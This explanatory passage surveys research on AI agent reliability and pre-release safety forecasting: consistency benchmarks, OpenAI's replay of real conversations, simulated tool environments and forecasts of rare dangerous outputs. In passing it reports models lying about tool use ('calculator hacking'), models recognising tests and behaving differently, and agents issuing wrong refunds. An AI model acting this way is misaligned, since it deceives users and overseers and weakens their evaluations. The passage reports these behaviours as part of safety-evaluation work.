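Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of every task and ran tests in which tools failed with a probability of 20 percent.

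Over these two years accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer safety rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

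These measures deliberately separate reliability from ability, which limits what they can say about the probability of failure. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2s − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A company that needs a bound on the failure rate must therefore count failures on tasks from its own operational profile. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

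The measures are more useful for designing the system around the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 10 of every 100 tasks and hands the 10 it is least confident about to a person. If those 10 include 6 of its failures, it fails on only 4 of the remaining 90, or 4.4 percent. If its confidence is unrelated to success, it still fails on 10 percent of the tasks it keeps. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did. On GAIA, however, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, which this design requires.

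### Replaying real conversations

Companies that already run a popular chatbot have a record of its operational profile. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this record to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates.

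OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It compared replay with OpenAI's existing set of prompts that had caused trouble before, which covers nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour in one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the existing prompts did so in 7. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7.

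Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting GPT-5.4's rates by assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model. This simpler method did about as well as replay, which was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Where rates really changed, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories, and these are the cases in which a company most needs a forecast. The GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't strictly made before release, because the researchers revised them in April 2026, when the model was already in use. They had not yet looked at the results, but they corrected two errors in the comparison data afterwards.

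The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The profile was then correct, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial test environment, which caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

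Even an old public profile gave useful results, which is encouraging for anyone who has to borrow a profile from an older system. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But these models were closely related and did similar work, and the study left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files.

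Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Replay also avoids this problem. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9 percent.

#### Replay with tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions can have lasting effects, such as when an unreleased agent deletes a file during a test on a live system. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. The simulating model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past responses from the same tools, and it had read-only access to network services. Another model was then given pairs of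 real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, that figure fell to 11.6 percent.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler simulation that the bank Nubank uses to screen its customer-service agents before they meet customers. Tools that would change something instead return made-up responses in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. It can't show what happens when a real payment system is slow or an earlier action has changed the account, so Nubank still decides whether to deploy based on results with real customers.

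### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour that rare could still occur thousands of times a day in a chatbot that answers a billion messages daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures from much smaller tests.

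A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers estimate this chance for every question in the test set and look at how the highest chance grows with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest of 10,000 questions then has a chance of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this relationship to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

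To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared them with the highest chance of eliciting instructions found among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a dangerous answer is likely to appear at scale, but not to support precise claims about reliability.

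The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts from a similar approach, which used 30 percent of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst risks among the rest. That split was random, so both parts came from the same distribution, but a company can't be sure that its users will ask the kinds of questions it tested.

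### Whether an agent's profile can be known in advance

One objection to operational testing of agents is that nobody knows beforehand what people will ask them to do. A new tool attracts new kinds of request that are missing from records of past use. An agent's own actions also affect what it faces next. If it misnames a file in its third step, for example, it has a different task in its fourth. For such reasons, Zhao limits his proposals to language-model services and says that agents need further modelling. HIP-LLM excludes agents because it requires every task to start afresh. Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a large change in what a model can do.

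The objection seems right for an agent that may do anything a user asks. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the agent a narrower job, though this makes the agent less useful. Zhao's billing assistant has such a job, so the company can estimate the assistant's operational profile from past calls. The same approach works for an agent that issues refunds, if the company limits the refund amounts and the accounts the agent can reach. Tests of the refund agent also have to record its actions, because it can send a correct final message after doing something harmful.

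If the proportions of different tasks are uncertain, the company can base its claim on the worst plausible profile. For example, if it knows only that between 20 and 80 percent of the questions will be of the BoolQ kind, it can expect a success rate of at least 62.3 percent from GPT-4o and at least 85.2 percent from Sonnet 4.5, before allowing for sampling error. Claims are easier to make about a model that does equally well on every kind of task, because the profile hardly matters, but they still cover only the kinds of task that somebody has tested.

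Monitoring can reveal some of what was missing. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing the model's instructions. An estimate from before the release can therefore go out of date within weeks. Frequent checks bring a statistical problem of their own. If a company tests every month at the 5 percent level whether its agent has become worse, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

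1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

so it needs a stricter rule for each check.

Zhao would reassess a language-model service after changes such as a new model, new instructions, different users or a revised grading scheme. The company can do this only if it learns about the changes, so it has reason to insist on a contract with the provider that fixes the model version or requires advance notice. Reassessment also doesn't help against attackers, who look for whatever makes the agent fail and so don't follow any profile measured in the past. When there is too little evidence for a useful bound, Zhao thinks the assessor should report that the claim is unsupported. The company could then have the agent draft actions for a person to approve, and use those cases as the first records of its profile.
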